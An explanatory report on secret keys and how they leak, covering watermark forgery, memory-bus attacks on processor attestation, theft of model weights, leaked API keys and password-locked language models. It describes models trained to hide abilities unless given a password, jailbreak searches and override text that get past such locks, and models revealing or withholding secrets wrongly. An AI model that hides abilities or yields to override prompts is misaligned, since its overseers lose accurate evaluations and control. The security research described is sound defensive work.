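Hosted detectors can also help forgers, because randomised keys work partly by leaving forgers unsure which of their attempts will pass. If 26% of forgeries pass and the attempts are independent, a forger who makes ten has a 95% chance that at least one will pass, and he can use an open detector to find it. Limiting the number of checks per user would slow him down. Publicly detectable watermarks avoid this problem because nobody can feasibly forge a signature by trial and error, though the provider can't limit the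 number of checks.

The provider still has to guard the private key on its generating servers.

### After a watermark key leaks

A thief can copy a watermark key without removing the original, and the detector gives text forged with the copy the same scores as genuine text. Choosing among several keys at random helps the provider notice forgers who have only learned the watermark's pattern, because many of their forgeries match two or more keys. If half do, there is a 97% chance that at least one of five forgeries will expose the forger. Forgeries made with a stolen key don't produce these multiple matches. The provider could check disputed text against a record of everything its model writes, but it would then have to store its customers' conversations.

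The provider can revoke a leaked key by setting its detectors to ignore it, but then every genuine text watermarked with that key becomes unverifiable. The provider could make an exception for texts that an independent source, such as a web archive, shows to be older than the leak, as can be done for old signatures after a signing key is stolen.

Replacing the key is the easy part for a provider that runs both the generator and the detector. It can change the key on its own servers without customers doing anything, whereas Postbank had to replace 12 million cards. The detector has to keep old keys to verify old texts, but this makes detection only slightly harder. If a provider changed its key every month for five years, its detector would have to test 60 keys. To keep false alarms at 1% overall, the provider would have to raise the threshold from a z of about 2.3 to about 3.6. The 200-token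 text would then need 72 green tokens instead of 65. But the maker of an open model with a preset key can't change the copies people have already downloaded.

Rotating keys protects less against forgery than these numbers suggest. As long as the detector accepts January's key, anyone who learned January's pattern can keep forging text that appears to date from January.

A provider could in principle go further and give every user a separate key, as a bank does with cards. Someone who learned the pattern from his own account could then forge only text traceable to that account. The detector would have to test all the keys, which for 100 million users would raise the threshold to about 6.4. The 200-token text, which scored 6.5, would barely exceed it. But the watermark would reveal which customer had generated a text, something Anthropic says its watermark can't do.

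## Keys that vouch for cameras, processors and AI servers

A watermark detector needs the generator's secret, but anyone can check a signature that a device makes with its own private key. Many server processors and some cameras can make such signatures. Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its hardware and the software it is running. Customers use it to decide whether to trust a remote computer with confidential data or an AI model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

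### How a processor proves what it is running

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a computer whose contents the computer's operator should be unable to read or alter. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that it separates the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it and from the customer whose data the chip processes. Suppose a hospital wants to send patient records to an AI model on a rented server:

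1. At the factory, the maker gives each processor its own secret, from which the processor derives a private signing key. The maker issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the AI software starts inside the TEE, the processor computes a fingerprint of it.
3. The hospital sends a random number. The processor signs a report containing this number, the fingerprint, its own firmware version and a public key for an encrypted connection.
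4. The hospital checks the certificate and the signature, then compares the fingerprint with that of the software it expects.
5. If everything matches, the hospital sends the records over the encrypted connection, which ends inside the TEE. An AI developer can release the key to encrypted model weights in the same way.

Every processor has its own key, as every card does in the office with 5,000 staff. But the office lists which cards may open each door, while the hospital accepts any processor the maker has certified. An attacker can buy one such processor, extract its key and use it to sign a report with the fingerprint the hospital expects. The hospital then sends the records to an unprotected computer.

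The stolen key also works against every other customer who accepts any genuine processor. Attacking n of them costs R + E + n·c, the first section's formula for a shared key, even though each processor has its own key. Separate keys help only after someone discovers the theft and the maker revokes the compromised processor's certificate.

### The memory-bus studies of 2025

A server's main memory sits on modules outside the processor, so the processor encrypts what a TEE stores there. In autumn 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published two studies, WireTap and TEE.fail, in which they placed a probe between the memory and the rest of the machine. WireTap covered Intel servers with the older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail extended the attack to DDR5, which current Intel and AMD server processors use.

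Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 from parts that hobbyists can buy second-hand. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an overview by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that obtaining a signing key takes under 45 minutes with WireTap and about 15 with TEE.fail.

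Both studies exploited the way server processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value, so someone watching the traffic can recognise repeated values without decrypting them. Intel's earlier TEE for personal computers varied the encryption with every write but could protect only 512 MB of memory, while its server version can protect up to 1 TB.

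Chuang and colleagues obtained the provisioning certification key, which certifies a machine's other attestation keys, from Intel machines. They could then sign reports for both of Intel's TEE designs: SGX, which protects a single program, and TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine. This let them falsely certify that any software was running under full protection. One forged TDX report contained nonsensical fingerprints and still passed Intel's standard check at the highest trust level, "UpToDate".

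On AMD, the researchers extracted signing keys that a program was using inside a protected virtual machine, so data in AMD's TEE is also at risk, but they did not report obtaining AMD's own attestation keys. Sakurai (2026) points out in *TEE Anchor* that Intel's design is more exposed than AMD's because it holds its attestation keys in main memory.

AI servers usually run their models on graphics processors (GPUs), and NVIDIA's GPUs can sign their own attestation reports. Such a report shows that a genuine GPU is running in protected mode, but not which computer it is in. The verifier relies on the attested software on the main processor to confirm that the GPU is in the same computer. Chuang and colleagues could forge the main processor's report, so this check was no longer reliable. Without extracting a key from the GPU, they presented a GPU report from a different computer as their own,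 and a chat application for a language model passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection.

Both makers consider these physical attacks out of scope for their products. Intel restates its earlier position in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues agree that the makers designed server TEEs for data centres whose operators provide the physical security, but many customers use TEEs because they don't want to trust the operator.

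Intel does repair software flaws. *SgxPectre Attacks* (2018) describes an earlier theft of attestation keys by software alone. Intel responded by updating the processors' microcode (their lowest-level instructions), and its attestation service began to flag processors without the update. According to *TDX Security Update 2026.08.11* (2026), operators had already patched two TDX flaws when the flaws became public in August 2026. But Intel has indicated that microcode can't change how a processor encrypts memory. Sakurai concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic as of 2026.

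### Checking whose machine it is

Attaching a probe requires access to the machine, so the follow-up work has concentrated on proving that a processor is in a guarded building, which an ordinary attestation report does not show. According to the Ritual engineer's overview, Google publishes the firmware for its protected virtual machines, and someone who runs it at home on a TDX processor can produce a report that looks exactly like one from Google's data centre. Microsoft and Amazon sign a statement that the machine is theirs.

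In Sakurai's scheme, the organisation that runs a data centre signs a certificate for each processor's unique identity number. After the usual attestation, the verifier checks that the number in the report appears in one of these certificates. An attacker who extracts a key from his own processor can still forge reports, but the maker's certificate ties that key to the processor's number, which the organisation has never certified. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds.

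Intel has a similar scheme, the Platform Ownership Endorsement. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft from July, sets out its format. An endorsement made with Intel's tool lasts five years by default, and the format has no built-in way to revoke it. If a data centre sells a server after a year, the buyer could have four years to extract its key and pass the server off as a guarded machine. The draft advises owners to keep the period short. Sakurai's version includes a revocation list, so an organisation can withdraw a machine without waiting for the processor's maker.

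Other schemes rely on different evidence. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) adds a signature from a separate security chip that the cloud provider has certified. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a similarly named group of companies, sends people to confirm each processor's location, which is slow.

All of these schemes require the customer to trust whoever guards the building. That trust is reasonable for a large cloud company with armed guards and a reputation to lose, but an insider with 15 minutes and the right equipment could still extract a key on the approved list. A processor might also arrive with its key already stolen. Sakurai suggests that organisations reset machines when they install them, so that keys taken earlier are useless.

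### Secret Network's master key

Secret Network is a blockchain that runs programs on encrypted data. Its validators, the computers that process transactions, all held the same master key inside SGX. A new computer received a copy of the key after proving by attestation that it was running the right software on a genuine processor.

The roughly 50 validators were not the only computers with the key. Blockworks' *Secret Network Crypto Transactions Not So Secret After All* reports that researchers extracted it by running an ordinary node, which anyone could do, on a processor with a known flaw. The WireTap team later forged an attestation report, joined the project's test network and received that network's key. In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues extracted a node's own private key from its TEE and used it to obtain the master key, without needing to attack attestation.

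The Ritual engineer points out that adding operators makes false results easier to catch but secrets harder to protect. If ten operators run the same calculation, one honest operator is enough to expose a false result, but if all ten hold the same secret, any of them can leak it.

After WireTap, Secret Network stopped accepting new nodes, allowed only a list of known ones and replaced the master key. It had no evidence that anyone had stolen the old key from the main network, and the researchers said they had attacked only the test network. Secret Network later began admitting validators approved by vote, as well as any machine on Microsoft's Azure cloud, which provides a signature showing where the machine is.

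As with film discs already sold, replacing the key does not protect old records, which anyone may have copied from the blockchain. The nodes also need the old keys to read older data, according to the project's roadmap (Secret Network, 2026). An attacker who breaks into a node today may therefore obtain several generations of keys at once. The project is considering splitting the key so that no node stores all of it, but says this would not fully protect against the memory-bus attacks.

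Oasis, a rival network, says it changes its transaction keys at regular intervals and securely erases the old ones, much as a DUKPT payment terminal does. It says someone who broke into one of its TEEs could not decrypt past transactions.

### Signed photographs and the Nikon Z6III

Cameras can use the same kind of key to show where a photograph came from. The common standard is C2PA (Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity). When someone takes a picture, the camera computes fingerprints of the image and of details such as the time and settings. It signs these with its private key and attaches the result to the file with a certificate. Editing software can add signed records of later changes. Anyone can remove the signatures by saving the image without its attached data.

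A news agency that accepts pictures from any certified camera has the same problem as the hospital. One extracted key could sign any number of false pictures. In 2025 a photographer found that he could get false pictures signed without extracting a key.

Nikon added C2PA to its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025. Adam Horshack found that the camera's multiple-exposure function accepted an image file from another camera and signed the result as its own photograph. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* reports that he used this to get a valid signature for an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. The cryptography worked correctly for someone who should not have been able to use it, as in the refund attack on German payment terminals.

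Nikon suspended the service and then revoked every certificate it had issued since the launch, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. Revoking only Horshack's certificate would not have been enough, because any owner could have used the same function and nobody could tell from a signature whether they had. Honest photographers therefore lost the proof attached to their genuine pictures. Separate keys did not help them, because the flaw was in software that all the cameras shared.

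Revoking the certificates did not stop the false pictures from passing, because the standard checking software could look up revocations but did not do so by default. When Horshack forced it to check, his pictures failed. heise online's *Photo news* reports that Nikon switched off its own verification site for all its cameras while other sites went on accepting the images. Nikon could not change those sites. It also could not immediately stop cameras that already had certificates from signing, because a camera lost its certificate only when its owner next connected it to Nikon's online service.

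Short-lived certificates would have dealt with that last problem, since they expire even in a camera that stays offline. Old pictures then need independent timestamps to show that they were signed before the certificate expired. Canon (2026) includes such timestamps in the system it began offering to news organisations in May, and warns that the camera's own clock may be wrong.

Google's Pixel 10 phones, introduced in 2025, go further and use a new key and certificate for each photograph. This protects privacy, because nobody can use the key to link two pictures to the same phone. It also makes a used key useless to a thief. But the phone must prove to Google that it is genuine before it receives more certificates, and that proof depends on a long-lived secret. An attacker who extracted that secret might obtain new certificates until Google noticed. Single-use keys would not have prevented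 Nikon's problem either, because the faulty camera would still have signed the pug image with a new key.

### When a device key leaks

An attacker can extract a key from a machine he owns without anyone else seeing, as with Siemens's controllers. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest operator of BuilderNet, a system that assembles Ethereum transactions, could use forged attestation to trade ahead of its users without detection. Verifiers might become suspicious if one processor's identity appeared in many places at once, but only if they compared their records.

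Revocation can also be slow. Someone first has to report the stolen key to the processor's maker, and the maker may take time to act, as Sakurai notes. According to a timeline by the security blog Unmitigated Risk, in 2022 some vulnerable SGX machines kept their trusted status for months after researchers disclosed the flaws. Intel and AMD could in principle reject every processor vulnerable to the memory-bus attacks, but this would cut off nearly all server TEEs now on the market.

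| Safeguard | Where the secret sits | What one copy gives | Noticing a leak and cutting it off | Replacing the secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor attestation | A separate key in each processor | Forged reports for any verifier that accepts all genuine processors | Hard to notice; the maker can revoke one processor | A reset creates new keys, but the same attack can extract them |
| Secret Network | The same master key in every node | All data encrypted with that key | Hard to notice; no way to revoke one node's copy | A network upgrade, which leaves old data exposed |
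| Signed photographs | A separate key in each camera, or one for each picture | False pictures with valid signatures | A false picture may give it away; revocation works only if verifiers check | New certificates, after a software repair if the camera was at fault |

Keys could also leak from the manufacturer. According to Sakurai, it knows each processor's attestation key or the secret it is derived from. A thief who copied these secrets could impersonate a great many processors, as the Postbank thieves could with their printed master key.

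### Keys in AI chips

Governments that restrict exports of AI chips want to know where the chips end up. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, proposed requiring exported chips to have a way to verify their location. In December 2025 NVIDIA said it had built software that estimates a chip's location from how long it takes to exchange messages with the company's servers. Customers could choose whether to install it, so it offered little protection against owners who wanted to hide where their chips were.

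In the usual proposal for checking a chip's location, a server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 km away. A slow connection can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. But an owner who has extracted the chip's key can send the chip anywhere in the world and have an ordinary computer near the server answer in its place.

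Separate keys are more useful here than in the hospital's case because the authority is asking about a particular chip. A smuggler can't use one chip's key to answer for another, so he needs 1,000 keys for 1,000 chips. This may still not deter him. In an invented example where each chip sells for $30,000 and each key costs $1,000 to extract, the keys add only about 3% to his costs.

TEE.fail does not prove that anyone can extract these keys. It obtained keys from Intel's main processors through their removable memory modules, while a large AI chip's memory usually sits inside the same package as the chip and is harder to reach. But the smuggler would have the chip for as long as he liked, which is the situation that Intel and AMD exclude from their guarantees. *Attestable Audit* (October 2026), a paper on checking confidential software, advises against giving a machine to anyone with an incentive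 to cheat and recommends a neutral host such as a cloud company. Officials enforcing export controls can't follow this advice when the chip's owner is the suspect.

The 2026 schemes for identifying a processor's owner don't solve the problem. Intel's and Sakurai's both cover main processors but not GPUs, and they rely on the owner to tell the truth.

An authority might want signed reports showing that a data centre is not training a model above a certain size. The owner could forge a report from the main processor that names an approved program and attach a genuine report from a GPU elsewhere, as Chuang and colleagues did. If usage is instead limited through licences, the chip can check the maker's signature on each licence with a public key, so it contains no secret for the owner to steal, though the owner may still try to disable the check.

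The authority would probably not notice a stolen key from the answers alone, and revoking the key would not bring the chip back. Replacing the key would require access to a chip the owner has already moved. Physical inspections would help reveal the theft. If an owner has smuggled away 50 of 1,000 chips, inspectors who look for 60 of them at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. They would also have to verify that the chips they find are genuine, since a serial-number label is easier to copy than a key.

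## Model weights and service keys stored on many machines

Every machine that runs a model holds a complete copy of the same weights, even if the developer requires attestation before sending them. The developer's safeguards depend on this shared secret because it can monitor requests and close abusive accounts only while people have to use the model through its servers. AI products also contain service keys for logging in to other companies' systems, but these are much easier to replace.

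### Why a stolen model keeps working

A thief can use a stolen model without access to its owner's systems, whereas a stolen key is useful only on systems that accept it. Besides the weights, the thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, according to the research organisation RAND (2024). RAND estimated that the computing power costs under half a cent per thousand tokens, and the thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights. By comparison, training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, enough to pay for more than 15 trillion tokens at that price.

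The developer can't revoke stolen weights, because they work without anyone's approval. The thief can run them on his own computers and get the same answers as the developer's customers, without the monitoring. The developer can train a new model to replace its own copies, but the thief still has the old one. The stolen model becomes less valuable as better ones appear, which matters to a competitor but much less to someone who wants it for a task it can already do.

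RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Both leaks apparently began with copies that the developers had given to outsiders. Meta had supplied its model to approved researchers, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. A developer that gives each recipient a slightly different copy can trace a leak to its source, as broadcasters do with pirate decoders, but it can't undo the leak.

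### Encryption at rest

Encryption at rest protects the weights while they are stored on a disk. It usually works like this:

1. The developer encrypts the file of weights with a data key.
2. A key management system encrypts the data key with a key of its own, which never leaves the system.
3. When a server needs to run the model, it proves its identity to the key management system and receives the data key.
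4. The server decrypts the file and loads the weights into memory.

If the weights are encrypted in storage, someone who steals the disk or a backup can't read them. But the server must decrypt them to run the model, because it produces each token by multiplying the weights by numbers that represent the text. Anyone who controls the running machine can then copy the decrypted weights from memory. Methods exist for calculating with encrypted numbers, but they are far too slow for a large model.

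Encrypting each server's copy of the weights with a different key wouldn't help either, because decrypting any one copy would reveal the same weights.

### Models inside phone apps

Some developers build a model into a phone app so that the app works offline and the user's photos or speech stay on the phone. An attacker can then install the app on a phone they control.

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, examined 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores and found machine-learning models in 1,468 of them. In 602 of these apps, or 41%, the models had no encryption, so anyone could copy them by unpacking the app. On Google Play, 26% of the machine-learning apps encrypted their models, compared with 66% in one of the Chinese stores.

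To attack the encrypted models, the researchers ran the apps on their own phone and inserted code that monitored the apps' memory. An app decrypts its model into memory before using it and usually frees that memory afterwards, so the inserted code copied the contents just before they were freed. The method didn't require great skill, and it extracted models from 66% of the protected apps they attacked. Some developers had encrypted a model several times or encrypted the app's code as well, but the model still ended up in memory unencrypted.

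Many apps also used the same models, because their developers had bought them from the same suppliers. The researchers extracted 18 different models that together affected 347 apps. The most widely shared encrypted model, which checks that a camera is seeing a living face and not a photograph, appeared in 81 apps. An attacker with a copy of such a model can test pictures on it in private until one fools it, then try that picture on any app that uses the model. Here the weights work like a shared key, because extracting them from one app helps an attacker against the others.

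Suppliers tried to control who used their models by having the software check an app's licence before releasing the decryption key. But Sun and colleagues found 60 cases of different companies using the same licence, including one licence shared by 12 companies.

A phone could in principle run the model inside a protected area of its processor, but 54% of the machine-learning apps used the phone's graphics processor for speed, and software in the protected area could not easily use it. Since 2020, Apple has also let developers put an encrypted model in the app, and the phone fetches the key from Apple's servers when the app first loads the model. This stops people from copying the model out of the app's files, but the phone still has to decrypt the model to run it. The 2020 percentages may no longer describe today's apps, but an attacker who controls the phone can still look for the model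 in memory.

### Guarding the weights of hosted models

The largest models run in data centres, where the developer can control access to them. For a study of weight theft, RAND interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 methods, including bribing employees, breaking in through a supplier and finding a forgotten copy with weaker protection. It then described five levels of security, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last.

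RAND's second level requires the developer to keep all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems. RAND treats this as a precondition for many other protections, because a developer can't guard copies it doesn't know about. But this level does not address the threat from insiders, which RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a company at this level.

At the third level, employees can use the weights only through software that makes the weights hard to copy. Most work on a model doesn't require reading the whole weights file. A researcher can send the model a question and get the answer, much as a server can get a signature from a hardware security module without reading the key. Sensitive operations also require approval from more than one person.

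The fourth level, designed to stop most operations by leading state-sponsored groups, adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave the systems storing the weights. This works because weights are very large. Suppose a model takes up 2 terabytes and its servers send customers 100,000 tokens per second, at about 4 bytes per token. An attacker with an unrestricted 10-gigabit connection could copy the weights in under half an hour. If the hardware lets out only as much data as the customers' answers require, copying the weights would take 58 days using the entire connection, or nearly 16 years if the attacker had to hide the theft in 1% of the traffic. An ordinary cryptographic key is so short that no such limit could prevent its theft.

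An attacker could copy the weights out faster by rounding them, which makes the file several times smaller and the model somewhat worse. A limit on outbound traffic also doesn't stop someone from walking out with a disk. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to restrict outbound traffic from the systems that hold its weights and that access to them required a second person's approval.

An attacker can also imitate a model without copying its weights, by collecting its answers and training another model on them. Forgers learn a watermark's pattern in a similar way. RAND recommends limiting how many requests one account can make. Training methods are even harder to contain. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that some can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen, whereas the weights are a single digital object that a company can lock away.

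Some customers want to run a model on their own hardware, often because they can't send their data elsewhere. Google has offered its Gemini models for customers' own data centres since 2025. The customer then controls the building, the staff and usually the network connection, so the developer must rely on contracts and on the processors' protected areas. The memory-bus attacks put the security of those areas in doubt. Each customer also adds another place where a leak can happen.

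The developer might never find out that its model weights were stolen. SecurityWeek points out that a skilled attacker can copy weights and leave without changing the original file. The attacker can then run the model privately, so nothing they do with it appears in the developer's records.

### The Rabbit R1's keys

Many AI products send part of their work to other companies' services. Each request includes an API key, a string of characters that identifies the account to charge and determines what the sender may do.

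The Rabbit R1, a pocket-sized AI assistant released in 2024, used services of this kind for speech, maps and restaurant reviews. That May, a group of hobbyists who were taking the product apart gained access to the company's source code and found keys to four services written into it, according to the group's own report, Rabbitude (2024). The most powerful key was for ElevenLabs, which turned the assistant's answers into speech. It belonged to an account that served every R1, so its holder could read all the answers the devices had ever spoken, change future ones, or make every R1 unusable by deleting the voices.

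The group said it had not used the keys to cause harm. To prove it had access to Rabbit's systems, it emailed a journalist from the company's internal addresses (404 Media, *Researchers Prove Rabbit AI Breach By Sending Email to Us as Admin*).

The keys were in Rabbit's code and apparently not on the devices, so taking an R1 apart would not have revealed them. But everyone who had a copy of the code also had the keys. Rabbit later said an employee had leaked them, and argued that this was not a breach of its security systems. 404 Media's *Rabbit Says Breach 'Not Caused by a Breach'* rejects that argument because attackers often get into companies through employees.

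Rabbitude said Rabbit knew of the leak and left the keys working for more than a month. Rabbit (2024) says it heard on 25 June that outsiders might have working keys. It replaced them by the next afternoon, which briefly interrupted the devices' service but required nothing from customers. It then moved other secrets out of its code into a dedicated store. It found no sign that anyone had stolen customer data.

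A key with fewer permissions would have allowed less damage. The R1 needed only to turn text into speech, not to delete voices or read every past answer. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends giving each application its own token with only the access it needs.

### Google keys that became secret later

Google's API keys for services such as Maps were public by design and became sensitive only later. They identified a customer's project for billing. For more than a decade, Google said the keys were not secrets and told developers to paste them into their webpages.

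*Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* (Leon, February 2026) showed that a company's existing Google Maps keys, which had not been secrets, could start working for Gemini without warning if anyone in the company switched on Gemini for the same project. A visitor to the company's website could then copy the key from the page, read files the company had uploaded to Gemini, and use the model at the company's expense. A search of a large web archive from November 2025 found 2,863 live keys with this problem, including keys belonging to financial institutions, security companies and Google itself.

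Phone apps had the same weakness. ThaiCERT's *Hardcoded Google API Keys in Android Apps Expose Gemini AI Access* (2026) describes 32 such keys in 22 popular apps with more than 500 million users combined. Each app gave all its users the same keys, and any user could extract them.

A single design decision at Google had exposed thousands of companies to the same attack, although each key opened only its own project. This makes it a class break without a common key. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) cites a developer's complaint of $82,000 in charges within 48 hours of a key's theft.

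Google at first considered the behaviour intended, but reclassified it as a bug after Leon and his colleagues showed that it affected Google's own websites. One of the exposed Google keys had been public since at least February 2023, before the Gemini service existed. On 19 June 2026, about seven months after the first report, Gemini stopped accepting unrestricted keys, which work for every service in a project (Google, 2026). Google also planned to refuse all keys of the old type by September and replace them with a new type limited to Gemini by default. Project owners could restrict or replace their own keys at any time.

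### Unitree robots

Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, built the same encryption key into all its G1 humanoids, and into other models, according to Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China*. The key encrypted the name and password of the local Wi-Fi network, which a phone app sends to the robot over Bluetooth during setup.

The security researcher Andreas Makris published the keys in July 2025. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that in September he and Kevin Finisterre disclosed how an attacker could use them to take over a robot. The robot accepted anyone who could encrypt the word "unitree" with the shared keys. A second flaw then let the sender hide commands in the Wi-Fi details, which the robot ran with full control over its system. As with the Hue lamps, an infected robot could take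 over others within radio range. The researchers' published demonstration only restarted a robot.

They had first contacted Unitree in May, but the company stopped answering in July. On 29 September it said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon.

Unitree's firmware updates had a similar weakness. The company encrypted the updates, but an attacker could obtain the material needed to decrypt them, alter them and get a robot to accept the altered versions. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, this appeared to affect all the company's current products as of 26 February 2026. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442*, the finders' advisory, suggests using signatures instead, which would also have protected the Hue lamps. The attacker still needs special access to a robot or a way to interfere with update delivery.

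In August 2026 another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, published a new attack on the G1. Anyone within Bluetooth range could ask the robot for an encrypted copy of its Bluetooth key. Only Unitree's servers could decrypt it, but they did so for any user with a free account, without checking who owned the robot. According to *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026), this key, combined with flaws in the robot's software, gave the attacker full control. Unitree's private key stayed on its servers, as the shared key did in the German refund attack, but the servers used it to decrypt Bluetooth keys for people who had no right to them.

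Unitree added an ownership check to its servers about two months after Laflamme reported the problem. The check would have achieved little if every G1 had used the same key, so the robots apparently had separate keys by then. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that owners could still recover their own robots' keys, and that nobody had confirmed which firmware version, if any, fixed the software flaws.

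### How quickly a secret can be replaced

Rabbit could replace its keys within about a day because it controlled the code that used them. Companies that put a service key in a phone app have more trouble, because revoking the key cuts off everyone who hasn't installed the latest version. They can avoid this by keeping the service key on their own server. Each user's app then logs in to that server with a separate credential, and the server passes on only permitted requests. The company can replace the service key without updating the apps, or block one user without affecting the others.

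Replacing a key doesn't protect data that a thief has already copied, just as it doesn't protect discs already sold. If the thief has copied a model's weights, the unprotected data is the model itself.

A company can limit the damage from a leaked service key by restricting what the key can do and practising how to replace it. With model weights, it has to focus mostly on preventing theft, by keeping few copies and slowing any attempt to move them. After a theft, it can find out how the thief got in and use that to protect the next model.

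## Passwords and keys that unlock a model's restricted abilities

A developer may want to give some customers abilities that it withholds from everyone else. A doctor, for example, might need detailed answers about prescription drugs that a public chatbot refuses to give. Training a separate model for doctors would leave the developer with two models to maintain. A capability lock instead changes a single model so that it withholds certain abilities unless the user supplies a password or key.

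Password-locked language models began as a research tool for checking whether developers' tests for dangerous abilities would find ones that a model doesn't readily show. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues hid models' abilities by training them to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) notes that further training on a small number of examples was enough to bring the abilities out without the password. *LOCKET* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) points out that Greenblatt's team had not designed the lock to resist attack, but other researchers have since tried to turn the idea into a safeguard.

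### How SudoLM learns its key

In *SUDOLM* (2024), Liu, Wang and colleagues locked a language model's medical knowledge behind a key of ten random tokens. An authorised user puts the key in the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before the conversation starts. The researchers used about 7,300 patients' questions and doctors' answers from an online forum, most of them for training and the rest for testing, and added general questions. Each training example has two possible answers, one marked as better:

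| Question | Key in the prompt | Better answer | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Yes | The doctor's answer | A refusal |
| Medical | No | A refusal | The doctor's answer |
| General | No | A helpful answer | A refusal |

The training method, direct preference optimisation, makes the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely. For each answer, let g be the logarithm of a ratio: the model's current probability of giving that answer, divided by its probability before this training. The method minimises

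loss = −log σ(β·(g(better) − g(worse)))

Here σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and the constant β controls how far the model may drift from its starting point. The loss falls as the gap between the two answers grows. Medical questions appear both with and without the key, and only the key determines which answer is better, so the model learns to depend on the key.

In tests on three Llama models, SudoLM correctly answered or refused at least 99.7% of the questions. A model that ignored the key and always answered would have scored 60%. A GPT-4 grader gave the Llama 3 version's medical answers 92.5 points when the key was used, slightly more than the 91.8 it gave a model trained on the medical data without a lock. The SudoLM version's score on a general-knowledge test fell from 65.2 to 63.9.

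In a second experiment, the researchers locked facts about 20 of 200 invented authors. Accuracy was between 95% and 98%, only 4 to 7 percentage points above the 91% that a model ignoring the key would have scored.

A key of ten random tokens is hard to guess because Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^45 such keys, more than a 128-bit cipher has. Liu and colleagues tried 30 wrong keys made of 5, 10 or 20 random tokens, and the model refused every time. They concluded that only the exact key works, but this test can't rule out that a nearly correct key would work too, because the random keys were nothing like the right one.

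### One password for every user

The model has learned only one key, so all authorised users must have the same one, and any of them can pass it on. Suppose 5,000 doctors have it and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in a year. By the formula in the first section, the chance of at least one leak that year is over 99%. Anyone who gets the key can use all the locked knowledge. The developer can't tell which doctor leaked it, whereas a broadcaster could trace a leak if each subscriber had different keys.

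Liu and colleagues warn that a leak could lead to misuse, and they list the fixed key as a limitation of their design. To change the key, the developer has to retrain the model to ignore the old one and accept a new one, then deliver the new key to every doctor.

A developer could avoid retraining by writing the password into the system prompt and instructing the model to check it. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (Sam, Robey and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 500 scenarios. In each, the model received a password, a confidential fact and an instruction to reveal the fact only to users who supplied the password. GPT-4o never revealed the fact to users without the password, but it also withheld the fact from 17% of users who had the password. A small open model, Qwen-3 4B, revealed the password itself in 36% of cases. When users without the password added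 a standard text meant to override the rule, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept the secret only 40% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a model can always read a password in its prompt, and a clever request may get the model to repeat it.

Attackers can also get past a trained-in password lock without knowing the password. He et al. built password locks on three models and attacked them with automated methods that search for prompts a model will answer. The most effective method succeeded between 68% and 97% of the time, depending on the model and the locked ability. The researchers counted any reply without a refusal as a success, so some of the answers may have been wrong.

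### Nearly correct passwords

If the password to a hosted model leaked, the developer might try to avoid retraining the model by blocking every prompt that contained the password. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, give reason to doubt that this would work, although the password they studied had a different purpose. Their model had learned to give dangerous advice only when the password was present, and the developer then blocked the password so that nobody could elicit the advice. Altered spellings of the password still elicited it, and so did some wrong passwords, even though the training had included examples of wrong passwords. A filter that standardised the spelling before checking for the password did not solve the problem.

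An ordinary login system rejects a password if a single character is wrong. A language model converts the password into numbers, and similar text often produces similar numbers, so the model has no exact cutoff between a correct password and a nearly correct one. Ten random tokens may be harder to approximate than a single word, but SudoLM's tests did not cover this.

Africa and Holmes propose using a new token that no typed text can produce. The developer trains the token's internal representation, about 20 kilobytes of numbers, attaches it to the harmful examples during training, and removes the token before deploying the model. An earlier method used an English instruction in place of the token. With training on reckless sports advice, typing that instruction produced misaligned answers 32% of the time under the earlier method and 0.1% of the time under the token method.

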